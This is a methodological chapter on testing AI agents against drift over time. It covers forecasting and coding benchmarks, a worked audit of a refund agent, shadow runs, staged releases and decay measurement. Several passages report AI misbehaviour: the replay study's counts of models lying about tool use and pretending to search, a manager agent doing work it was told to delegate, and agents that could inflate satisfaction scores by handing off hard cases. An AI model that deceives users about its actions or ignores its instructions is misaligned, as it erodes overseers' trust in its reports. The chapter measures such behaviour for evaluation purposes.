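A forecasting benchmark can record a model's answer before the correct answer exists. ForecastBench takes many of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, and archives models' forecasts. The part of the archive that Zhang and Stadie used includes 1,646 yes-or-no questions settled between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026.

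Each of these questions also had a market or crowd forecast, saved before the outcome. Zhang and Stadie compared the model's Brier score with the crowd's to allow for difficulty. A hard month affects both scores, so it distorts the difference between them less than it distorts the model's score alone. The correction is incomplete because a model's knowledge also becomes outdated as questions move further past its cutoff.

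A model's stored forecast can differ from one it makes later on the same question. When Zhang and Stadie put old questions to GPT-5 again, its probabilities averaged 2.9 percentage points higher than those in the archive. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference was 2.1 points. A team comparing a stored result with a new run should therefore use the same instructions and settings for both, or it may mistake a change in procedure for leakage.

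Trading agents can face a similar test on live markets. The tester records each order before the next price is known, so the agent can't have memorised the result. The difficulty is that returns vary so much that skill takes a long time to show. If an agent's true yearly Sharpe ratio is S and its returns are independent over time, then after T years its average return will be about

S × √T

standard errors above zero. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, an agent needs about four years to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. After three months, it is only half a standard error above zero. Comparing two agents over the same days removes some of the noise, but both have still traded in only one kind of market.

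### Where the coding benchmarks stand in 2026

Leading models now solve nearly all of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and leakage into training data as reasons for dropping the benchmark in February 2026. Vals AI (2026), which tests language models, has also stopped running new models on it. The top score in Vals AI's results on 1 September was 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5. A score that high could reflect skill, memorisation or both, and it leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

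Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026) lists 860 Python tasks as of June, with new ones added every month. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the method to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, without checking them by hand.

A single month of leaderboard results supports few firm conclusions. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and the top 22 entries were within 9 points of one another (SWE-rebench, 2026). The reported standard error for Opus 4.6, 0.66 points, measures variation between repeated runs on the same 57 tasks. As an estimate of success on new tasks of this kind, 65.3% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. Differences between models are more certain because all the models attempted the same tasks.

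Scores from different months are even harder to compare. Kimi K2.5 rose from 37.9% in January to 58.5% in February. Between those months, the benchmark's developers removed worked examples from the prompt, dropped the 80-step limit, and began supplying the names of functions that some tests required. The tasks were also new, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Kimi K2 Thinking went from 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 in January to 1 point behind it in February.

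The date rule also excludes some of the newest models. GPT-5.4 was released on 5 March 2026, after all the February tasks, so its 62.8% score counts as possibly contaminated.

A benchmark with dated tasks goes out of date if people keep using the same edition while models' training cutoffs move later. *USA* (2026), a September study of training methods for language agents, uses version 6 of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems dated up to April 2025. None of these problems is from after the cutoff of a model trained on text up to June 2026.

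### How this differs from a company's own temporal holdout

Renewed benchmarks use late tasks so that a model can't have memorised the answers, whereas a company uses them mainly because its work may have changed. Memorisation is less of a concern for the company because most of its past decisions are private, so a language model is less likely to have read them.

SWE-rebench's 57 tasks for February came from 46 projects, so an agent worked on most projects only once. The agent started each task with the project as it stood at the time, without a memory or search index built from earlier work there. Such a test can't show whether an agent keeps following a project's old rules after they change. In the accounts office, a model could do equally well on new public tasks every month and still apply the old approval limit from the agent's stored examples.

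To measure drift in its own work, the office needs to test an agent with the memory, tools and instructions it plans to deploy on tasks from before and after a change in that work. Changes in the benchmark's score don't measure this drift. The score may fall from one month to the next only because harder projects entered the test.

Private tasks come closer to this but still fall short. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark built from the private code of real companies, each with its own rules and conventions. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, completed 38.8% of its runs, far below the scores of leading models on SWE-bench Verified. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and they may be harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. It also compares agents across different companies' code, not on one company's work before and after its rules changed.

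## Building a validation plan that respects time

A company that tests an agent on its own changing work has to decide where to split the record, how to grade old cases and what score counts as a pass. Each choice can move the result by several points. A team that makes these choices after seeing the scores will tend to favour the options that make its agent look good, so an auditor should ask for the plan in writing before the first run.

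Suppose an online shop wants an agent to decide refund requests. It has records up to late August 2026 and hopes to launch the agent in October.

### Intended use and the pass mark

The plan starts with how the shop will use the agent. The shop expects 85% of requests to come from customers it already knows. It will rebuild the agent every eight weeks and give it the new refund policy whenever the policy changes. The test therefore needs separate scores for known and new customers, as in the two-way split, and an eight-week run to cover the life of one version. It needs both even if an identity audit finds customers hard to recognise, because Hendel warns that an audit score of 0.5 does not show that a test is valid.

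Costs are a better basis for the pass mark than a round number. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the expected cost of a case:

cost = c_A × steps + (c_H − c_A) × handovers + λ × errors.

Here c_A is the cost of a step that the agent takes, c_H the cost of a step that a human takes, and λ the cost of an error the agent makes on its own. The numbers of steps, handovers and errors are averages per case. If the refund agent makes one decision per request, hands none over and succeeds with probability p, a request costs c_A + λ(1 − p). The agent is then cheaper than an employee who makes no errors if

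p > 1 − (c_H − c_A) / λ.

Suppose a decision costs $0.60 with the agent and $5.00 with an employee, and an error costs $20. The agent has to succeed more than 1 − 4.40/20 = 78% of the time to save money, so the shop sets its pass mark at 78%.

### Dating every part of the agent

Next, the auditor lists every part of the agent with the date of the latest information that influenced it. That date can be later than the date of the content itself. If a developer adds a request from 2025 to the prompt as a worked example because the agent failed on a similar one in June 2026, the example counts as information from June 2026.

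| Part | What to record | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact version, stated training cutoff, release date | Cutoff in January 2026, release in March |
| Fine-tuning data | Latest request and latest known outcome | Requests to 26 April, outcomes to 31 May |
| Prompts | Last edit and the latest results the writer had seen | 28 May |
| Worked examples | When someone chose them, and why | 20 May |
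| Memory | Latest note and latest outcome in it | Empty at the start |
| Search index | Date of the copy, and whether it shows later edits | 31 May |
| Tools | Version, and the date of the data they return | Orders as they stood on the day of each request |
| Policy documents | Dates on which each version was in force | The version in force on the day of each request |
| Grading rules | Date, and whether the writers had seen the agent's answers | 5 June, before the first run |

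Some parts of the agent, such as its memory and the policy documents, will keep changing in use. The rest will stay fixed until the next rebuild, and the latest date among them is 31 May, so the test can start on 1 June. The grading rules can be newer because they don't shape the agent, as long as nobody adjusts them to fit its answers.

### Running the test

The rest of the procedure has eight steps:

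1. **Leave a gap for outcomes.** Customers have 35 days to dispute a decision. On 31 May the shop has complete outcomes only for requests up to 26 April, so later requests stay out of the fine-tuning data.
2. **Seal a final period.** Someone outside the team keeps the requests from 27 July to 23 August.
3. **Freeze the agent.** Record the model version, settings, prompts and tools. For parts that will change in use, freeze the update schedule instead. On a test request from 10 July, the agent should see the policy of 10 July and remember only what it could have learned by then.
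4. **Draw the tasks.** Take 200 requests at random from each of the eight weeks between 1 June and 26 July, so that nobody picks the cases.
5. **Run each request five times**, always from the same frozen snapshot of the records.
6. **Score each week separately**, once every request has had its 35 days. If the last weeks had less time, some disputes would be missing and the agent would look too good.
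7. **Score a random holdout beside it.** Build a second version on requests drawn at random from the whole period up to 26 July, using as many as the first version used. Then score it on other requests from the same period.
8. **Open the sealed period once**, after any repairs.

The two versions in step 7 get equal amounts of data, as in Roth's comparison. In Hendel's experiments, controlling for training size changed the AUC by at most 0.0022, but a shop can't know beforehand whether the effect will be as small in its own data. If nothing in the agent depends on the shop's records, the shop doesn't need the second version and can run the same agent on both tests.

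The number of requests determines the precision. For a margin of error E at 95% confidence, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, use the standard formula

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

At a success rate of 78%, a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 1,650 independent requests, close to the 1,600 in the plan. The margin for a single week is almost 6 points.

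Running the same request several times shows how consistent an agent is, which testing more requests once each does not. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which describes a study of 14 models with five runs per task, argues that agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent always fails on the same fifth of requests, while another has a 20% chance of failing on any run of any request. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the first gets all five runs right on 80% of requests and the second on only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The shop could send the first agent's problem requests to staff once it had identified them, but it couldn't tell in advance which of the second agent's decisions would be wrong.

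Running the first agent five times on each request gives no more information than running it once, so the margin of error still depends on the 200 requests a week, not the 1,000 runs.

The auditor should also compare what the agent did in each run. Fournier and colleagues ran a group of agents 290 times on the same calculation, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. The manager agent had instructions to delegate and not to use tools itself, but in most runs it did the arithmetic directly. A refund agent could likewise approve the right amount without checking who requested it.

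The sealed period works only if the shop accepts the result. If the agent fails and the team uses the failures to repair it, those four weeks become development data, and the next test needs data from new weeks. The US standards agency NIST uses a related safeguard in a programme it launched in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme withholds test data from developers and will initially focus on models that process both images and text.

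### Grading old requests after a policy change

Suppose the shop shortens its return window from 60 days to 30 on 29 June. On 10 June, a customer had asked to return a jacket bought 45 days earlier. A refund was right at the time, but today it would be wrong. Whether the agent should approve the request in a test depends on which policy it receives:

| | Graded by the policy of 10 June | Graded by today's policy |
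|---|---|---|
| Agent receives the policy of 10 June | Valid: how the agent would have done then | Invalid: punishes the agent for following its instructions |
| Agent receives today's policy | Invalid: rewards the outdated answer | Valid: how the agent handles old requests under the new policy |

The main test uses the top left cell, because it replays the work as it happened. The bottom right cell is useful when a policy has changed recently and few new cases exist. For instance, it can reveal that an agent fine-tuned on old decisions still grants refunds after 45 days. The auditor should report the two results separately.

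Some old requests may be impossible to regrade because their records lack facts that only the new policy requires, such as a photo of the damage. The shop should drop those requests from the regraded test and state how many it dropped. Also, once customers know about the 30-day limit, fewer will ask for a refund after 45 days, so the old requests no longer represent the mix that the agent will face.

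The employee's original decision isn't always right either. Two people who know the policy could grade a sample without seeing the agent's decision, and the shop could use their disagreements to clarify the rules. They should also regrade some requests from the first week at the end, in case their standards have shifted. Besides distorting the success rate, grading errors can make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. When the Princeton University researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, almost all scores for how well agents predicted their own failures improved.

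### The refund agent's eight weeks

The temporal test gives these results:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84% | 82% | 85% | 80% | 78% | 76% | 77% | 74% |

The mean score is 79.5%, above the 78% mark. But a straight line fitted to the scores falls by about 1.5 points a week, and the last two weeks average 75.5%. A request costs the shop $4.70 at the mean score and $5.50 at the average for the last two weeks, compared with $5.00 when an employee handles it.

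Chance is unlikely to explain the decline. With 200 requests, a weekly score has a standard error of about 2.9 points under the most cautious assumption, that the five runs of each request always agree. The standard error of the slope is then 2.9/√42 = 0.44 points a week, where 42 is the sum of the squared distances of the eight weeks from their midpoint. The observed slope is more than three times as large. The last two weeks alone would be much weaker evidence, because their 95% interval, about 71% to 80%, includes the pass mark.

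Given the noise, a single drop in week 5 fits the scores about as well as a steady decline. The new return policy took effect at the start of that week, and success averaged 82.75% before it and 76.25% after it. If the decline is steady, the line gives 73% for week 9. If success dropped once and then stayed level, the best estimate is 76%. Both are below 78%, but the second has a margin of about 3 points, so the rate could still be slightly above 78%.

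The planned rebuilds make success even harder to forecast. If success fell because the agent's examples and index were getting old, each rebuild might bring it back to about 84%, and 79.5% would be a fair estimate of success over each version's life. If the requests had become harder, a new version might start near 74%. The shop can investigate by building a version with every date in the inventory moved four weeks later and scoring it on weeks 5 to 8. A result near 83% would suggest that the first version had become outdated. A result near 76% would be less conclusive, because even the newer version would have no fine-tuning cases from after the policy change, as the first complete outcomes under the new policy arrive only in August.

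If the written criterion was a mean success rate of at least 78%, the auditor has to report that the agent met it. The auditor can also report that the success rate fell during the test, that it was probably below 78% recently, and that the results don't show the agent will meet the criterion in October. The results don't establish why the rate fell or prove that it will keep falling. The auditor could reasonably recommend finding the cause, repairing the agent and testing the repaired version on the sealed weeks before it issues refunds on its own.

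A better criterion would have given the recent weeks more weight. Requiring at least 78% in every week would be too strict, because an agent with a steady success rate of 80% would fall below 78% at least once in eight weeks about 85% of the time. Requiring an average of at least 78% over the last four weeks is more reasonable. If requests are independent, the steady agent would fail that test only about 7% of the time, while the refund agent, at 76.25%, would fail it. The shop has to choose such a rule before it sees the scores.

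### Reading the random and temporal scores together

Suppose the version built on a random draw scores 86% on the random holdout. High and low in this table mean above and below the pass mark:

| Random | Temporal | What it may mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The work changed little in ways that matter, or a leak raised both scores | Transcripts, weekly scores and the sealed period |
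| High | Low | The agent does badly on later work, or the random split gave away too much | The second version's score on the late requests |
| Low | Low | The agent can't do the work, or the grading is wrong | Failed requests from every period |
| Low | High | Late requests were easier, or the agent suits the current policy better than the old one | Scores by type of request |

The refund agent falls in the first row based on its eight-week mean, but in the second based on its last two weeks, so an auditor shouldn't stop investigating just because the temporal mean is high.

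A high random score and a low temporal score suggest drift. The second version can be used to check this, as in the design for the purchasing log. If it also does badly on late requests that weren't used to build it, those requests are probably harder. If it does well, a rebuild may help the first version too, unless the second only learned accidental details, such as who was on duty that day.

When an agent scores low on both the random and temporal holdouts, dates are probably not the main problem. The agent may lack access to the order database or misunderstand the policy. Moving the cut date would waste time until the team has fixed such problems.

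The difference between the scores helps with diagnosis, but the shop can't skip the temporal test for later versions and simply subtract 6.5 points from their random scores, because the difference can change from one version to another. In the accounts office, the system that always paid mid-sized invoices scored 20 points lower on the late months than on the random holdout, while the unmodified agent scored 20 points higher. Subtracting 20 points from the unmodified agent's random score would have given a result 40 points too low.

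The difference also depends on the date of the cut, as it did for the malware detectors, and it has a margin of error. With 1,600 requests in each test, the margin for a 6.5-point difference is about 2.6 points. Subtracting the difference from the temporal score would be a mistake, because that score already includes the effect of later work.

### Short records and rare severe failures

A short record can hide a decline completely. If each of M weekly scores has a standard error σ, the standard error of the fitted slope is

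σ / √(M(M² − 1) / 12).

At 200 requests a week, shortening the test from eight weeks to four raises the standard error of the estimated weekly change from 0.44 to 1.3 points. A fall of 1.5 points a week would then be hard to distinguish from noise. To match the precision of the eight-week test, the shop would need 8.4 times as many requests each week. If it doesn't have them, the auditor should report that the test couldn't detect a decline of this size, rather than that there was none.

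A short record can also miss whole types of work. Pal and Bhattacharya express overall success as a weighted average:

success = (1 − B) × success on well-supported decisions + B × success on the rest,

where B is the share of decisions with few past examples. Suppose 20% of the shop's requests in January are gift returns without a receipt, and none came in during June and July. If the agent gets 85% of the other requests right, its overall success in January could be anywhere from 68% to 88%. More tests on summer requests wouldn't narrow that range. The shop could write gift-return tasks by hand and score them separately, or send such requests to staff until it has real examples.

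Rare severe failures need their own test because a success rate counts every error equally. Refusing a valid $15 refund and paying $5,000 to a thief each count as one failure. Even wrong advice can be costly. Pal and Bhattacharya cite Air Canada, which was liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares.

A test with no failures is weak evidence about events this rare. The calculation is the same as for leaks in a sample of transcripts. Fournier and colleagues use it to work out how many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour at least once with 95% confidence. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs requires 299. If the refund agent makes no severe mistakes on 1,600 requests, the true rate could still be almost 0.19%, or about 94 severe mistakes a year at 50,000 requests a year.

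The shop can write tasks designed to trigger the agent's worst mistakes, such as a request from a stolen account, and report those results separately so they don't distort the average. It can also limit the damage with controls outside the agent, such as a payment system that rejects any refund above $200 without an employee's approval.

The transcripts from the ordinary test can also reveal rule violations. The Princeton University researchers had a language model check each transcript against fixed rules, such as verifying the customer's identity and using the correct amount. The model quoted the evidence for each violation and rated its severity. On τ-bench, incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model tested.

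### What official guidance asks for

None of the main official texts requires a temporal holdout for an agent like this one. US bank guidance comes close for older kinds of model. The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, described back-testing as comparing forecasts with outcomes from a period not used to develop the model. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which lists "out-of-time" testing (on data from outside the development period) among the activities that testing "may include". It also names back-testing as an option and notes that validation can reveal a decline in performance over time.

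But the Federal Reserve says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, although banks still have to decide on suitable controls for them. The guidance therefore covers a conventional fraud model but not a language-model agent that issues refunds.

In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two regulators, issued a framework for bank examiners that covers agents (OCC, 2026). It applies to "super intelligence", the OCC's current term for AI. It advises examiners to focus on the consequences of failure, since a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*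 (2026), lists several points that match the plan for the refund agent. A bank may document an agent's permitted uses, data and actions before deployment and again after a material change, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

NIST's guidance covers agents, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. The announcement doesn't mention the dates of test tasks. The Princeton University researchers say the draft includes a practice on tracking results over time. They want NIST to add measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but they don't ask for tests on later tasks either.

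In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, still referred readers to the AI 800-2 draft for problems specific to testing agents. NAAIMES notes that many of the practices in its document on automated tests also apply to agents, but the document does not cover agent evaluations or how to interpret results.

In another report, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, and shows how to estimate the second with a statistical model. The method accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for drift, because next month's refund requests count as similar only if the work stays the same.

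The EU AI Act sets data and accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, which would not normally include a shop's refund agent. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, to the extent that its purpose requires. The article doesn't list time among these settings or require test data to be newer than training data, though a developer could still argue that outdated records are not representative. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life, but it doesn't require developers to show this with a split by date.

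TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, asks researchers to report when patient recruitment began and ended, when follow-up ended (if applicable), and how far ahead the model predicts. Researchers should also describe how they used the data for development and evaluation, and any differences between the two sets in setting, eligibility, outcomes or predictors. The guideline covers prediction models rather than agents, and it doesn't require evaluation on later patients. But readers of a study that follows it can see whether the evaluation data came from a later period than the development data.

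## Shadow runs and how long a test result stays valid

In the shop's test, the refund agent's decisions couldn't affect later requests, because customers had written all the requests weeks earlier. Once the agent is deployed, people will react to it. If it accepts vague descriptions of damage, customers may hear about it and send more vague claims. Employees may check fewer cases because the agent seems reliable. A replay of old records also can't include changes that haven't happened yet, such as a return policy that the shop adopts in November.

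*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that users' reactions can reverse a comparison between two models. In its example, 100 users of each model ask for a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's draft is excellent 80% of the time and the old model's only 10%. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get a merely usable one return with another routine request, and the rest leave. The new model succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the old one on 30%.

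| Second request | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Success rate | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model does at least as well on both kinds of email, yet its live score is 11 points lower. If both models had answered the old model's set of second requests (90 in total), the new one would have scored 87.8% and led by 4 points. The replay measures skill on a fixed set of requests, while the live test also includes how the model changes what people ask. Li proves that the two tests must rank the models the same way if the replay lead is large enough relative to how much the mix of requests shifts and how much the new model's success varies between kinds of request. By scoring each kind of request separately, the shop could tell whether a lower live score came from the model's skill or from a change in what people ask.

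Business processes have the same problem. In *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, a research agenda published in September 2026, Yang, Wu and colleagues point out that workers and business partners adapt once agents start to recommend suppliers or reassign work, so the next event log no longer comes from the distribution the agent learned from. They want tests to measure how good an agent's actions are after this feedback, and they say that deferring, asking for approval or refusing can be the correct answer.

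Yang and colleagues suggest combining event logs with process simulators, expert judgements and live experiments. They propose a public benchmark with a fixed core for repeatable comparisons, plus hidden scenarios that change over time and respond to the agent. They haven't built the benchmark yet. Simulated suppliers would also react only in the ways their designers thought of.

### Shadow runs

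In a shadow run, the agent works on live tasks, but the team blocks external writes and irreversible actions (*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, 2026). A shadow run is a temporal holdout whose test period is still in the future when the test begins, so the model can't have learned the outcomes in training, and a web search can't find them. But the shop has to save the agent's answer before an employee decides the request, or the agent may find the decision in the order record.

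A shadow run also tests the agent's connections to the shop's real systems. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) recommends shadow runs for smaller companies and says they can reveal missing data, fragile integrations, needless escalations and corrections that employees don't record. Exported archives often lack these details.

But only the employee's decision takes effect. If the agent would have asked a customer for a photo, the customer never sees the question, and nobody learns whether they would have sent one. Customers can dispute only the decision they received. So the shop still needs people to grade the agent's answers where they differ from the employee's, and it learns more about the agent's first step than about later ones.

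*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow phase for a program that checks an agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first live run, the checker raised a false alarm because about ten sources legitimately repeated the same star-rating field. The developers fixed the error the same day; it would otherwise have recurred daily. The checker then raised no alarms during a 26-day window whose rules the developers had registered in advance.

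Those 26 days are good evidence that the fix worked, but a checker that still raised a false alarm every nine or ten days would have had about a 5% chance of raising none in that time. They also don't show whether the checker would catch a real fabrication, since it flagged nothing. For that, the developers relied on a small offline test in which the checker caught all six planted problems.

### Staged release

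A staged release lets the agent act on a small share of tasks and increases the share if the results are good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the staged release after offline tests, simulations and a shadow run, and advises testing how to reverse a release before full deployment. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited releases for medical and research software, with stopping criteria set in advance.

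*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, released by Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers. Each version started with 1% of traffic. Versions with fewer failures offline also tended to do better live. The two best cut the offline failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised a customer satisfaction score by 37 points over the baseline.

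The offline scores ranked versions of this agent well, but they didn't predict how much satisfaction would rise for other agents. For Nubank's debt agent, the offline failure rate fell by only 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40 points. For its credit limit agent, two failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points and satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points. The bank had also used the offline tests to discard weak versions, so nobody knows how those would have done with customers. The researchers note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult cases to employees, so they report the score with the share of problems solved without an employee.

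A 1% stage is much less informative for a small company. With 50,000 requests a year, the shop would see about 10 requests a week at that stage. After eight weeks, the margin of error around a success rate of 78% would be about 9 points. A 10% stage would reduce the margin to about 3 points, and the shop could limit the damage from mistakes by including only cheap items.

A small stage can also miss reactions that depend on scale. Fraudsters have little reason to study an agent that handles one request in a hundred. Li assumes that users don't learn from one another, but acknowledges that they may. People can also react slowly. If customers have learned that the old system can't handle exchanges, they won't ask the new agent for one at first, so its improvement there won't show up until later.

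### Replaying recent conversations before a release

OpenAI tests new models on recent user traffic before releasing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
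3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use automatic graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, count the same misbehaviour in real conversations with the same graders.

The sample included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. In the main test, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, then compared the forecasts with about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They had registered forecasts before the release but replaced them in April after improving the replay, before anyone on the team had looked at the real results.

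These are four of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row shows the largest error, a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for several models. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

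In 11 of 20 categories, the replay forecast GPT-5.4's behavior better than the assumption that it would behave like GPT-5.2, but the replay's average score was no better. The replay was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories with large changes but in only three of the nine others. A replay is therefore most useful as a warning of large changes, and a shop that replaces the model in its agent should compare the replay's forecasts with the old version's live results.

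To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the real service. Without those differences, the change in conversations from one model to the other would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a company that replaces one model with a similar one. It is weaker evidence for cases where an agent first replaces employees, because customers may change their behaviour more.

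Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things outside the conversation. For coding agents, the researchers used 120,000 work sessions of OpenAI employees and had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A live service could still reveal later events, as a web search can.

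The replay covers one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would have answered. According to OpenAI, it also can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Personalisation is another difference from real use. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025), 800 users put fixed questions to ChatGPT and Gemini from their own accounts, and the answers varied more than in tests that sent each question without any history.

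### How to measure decay

To measure how fast an agent becomes outdated, a team can score a frozen version on successive later periods, as in the circuit board study. To separate the effect of the agent's age from that of harder tasks, the team can build several versions with different cut dates and test them on the same months. Suppose the shop gets these success rates:

| Version built on data up to | June | July | August |
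|---|---|---|---|
| End of May | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| End of June | | 83% | 79% |
| End of July | | | 82% |

The May version loses 8 points between June and August. A fresh version also scores 2 points lower in August than a fresh version did in June, so rebuilding can't recover those 2 points. The other 6 come from the May version's age.

Holzinger and Colletti built such tables for three datasets in *Drift Happens* (July 2026). The tasks were to predict sex from 37,921 American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013, star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews, and the subjects of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025. They trained each model on data up to and including a given period, then tested it on a held-out 30% of that period and on every later period. They defined decay as the average score on the last training period minus the average score on later periods, and reversed the subtraction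 for error measures.

On the portraits, the models that started highest lost the most:

| Model | Last building period | Later periods | Decay in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network, which looks for local details | 92.8% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Small simple network | 69.3% | 62.3% | 7.1 |

Holzinger and Colletti took networks pretrained on large image collections and changed only a final layer. These networks lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. The likely reason is that the convolutional networks relied on details such as hairstyles, which separate the sexes well in one decade and poorly in another. On the reviews, models that read words in order also performed best at first and declined fastest. On the scientific papers, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC, whatever their design.

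Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. But the convolutional network was still 17 points more accurate than the simple one on later periods, so fast decay alone is no reason to reject a model. The choice depends on how long the model has to last. If one agent starts at 90% and loses 2 points a month, and another starts at 84% and loses half a point a month, the second overtakes the first after four months. The first agent's average score since deployment stays higher until month eight. A team that rebuilds its agent every eight weeks should choose the first.

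These figures are averages over gaps of one period to many decades, so a company can't use them as a yearly rate of decay. None of the models was an agent.

### Updating an old model or starting again

Once a model has aged, a team can train a new one from scratch or continue training the old one. *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning* (Peleška and Šír, August 2026) compares these options on 12 prediction tasks from four databases, which cover online advertising, Formula 1, a question-and-answer site and clinical trials. After each new batch of records, Peleška and Šír trained one model from scratch on all the data and updated three others: one on the whole history, one on only the newest batch, and one on an equal mix of new and old records.

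In the final test, updating on the newest batch alone beat training from scratch on eight tasks, tied on one and lost on three. The differences were mostly small. In predicting which users of the question-and-answer site would earn a badge, updating had an AUC of 0.890, against 0.882 for training from scratch. In predicting the number of patients with adverse events in a trial, its average error was 46.0, against 48.1. After 100 training steps, the updated models often matched a fully trained new model.

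The comparison gives updated models an advantage on the largest tasks. Each round of training was limited to 2,000 steps of 128 examples, or 256,000 in total, while the badge task had 3.4 million training records. A new model could train on less than a tenth of them, but an updated model had also been trained in earlier rounds. With more training time, the new models might have matched the updated ones.

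Peleška and Šír also found that models built closer to the test period did better on 10 of the 12 tasks, and they attribute this to drift. Those models had more data as well as newer data, so drift may not explain the whole improvement.

They propose giving near-term results more weight. If α is a number between 0 and 1, a record in the i-th test window gets a weight proportional to

(1 − α)^(i − 1).

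With α = 0.3, records in the first three windows have weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.49. The choice of α changed the winner on only one of the five tasks with numerical predictions, which was predicting the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers. A company that rebuilds often could still use such weights, since its agent never has to work in the later windows.

After a policy change, an updated refund agent may be more likely than a new one to keep applying the old return limit. The shop has to test either agent as a new version.

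### When a result expires

A test result should state which version it covers and until when. If the score falls steadily, a simple estimate of how long it stays valid is

horizon = (tested score − margin of error − pass mark) / weekly decline.

An agent that scores 86% with a margin of 2 points and loses 1 point a week has a horizon of six weeks if the pass mark is 78%. The shop shouldn't set a horizon longer than the oldest age it has tested, because a steady decline may suddenly speed up.

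The horizon starts when the data used to build the agent ends, not on the launch date. The shop froze its refund agent on 31 May and wants to launch in October, when that version will be at least 17 weeks old. The test, including the sealed weeks, covers only the first 12 weeks after the freeze, so the shop should rebuild the agent in September and give the new version at least a short shadow run.

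Some events should end a result early:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new language model | The whole test, including the tasks designed to trigger severe failures |
| A changed tool or data source | Requests that use it, and a sample of the others |
| A new policy | Old requests graded by the new policy, then the first real ones |
| A fall in monitored success | Recent failures first, then the repaired version on later requests |

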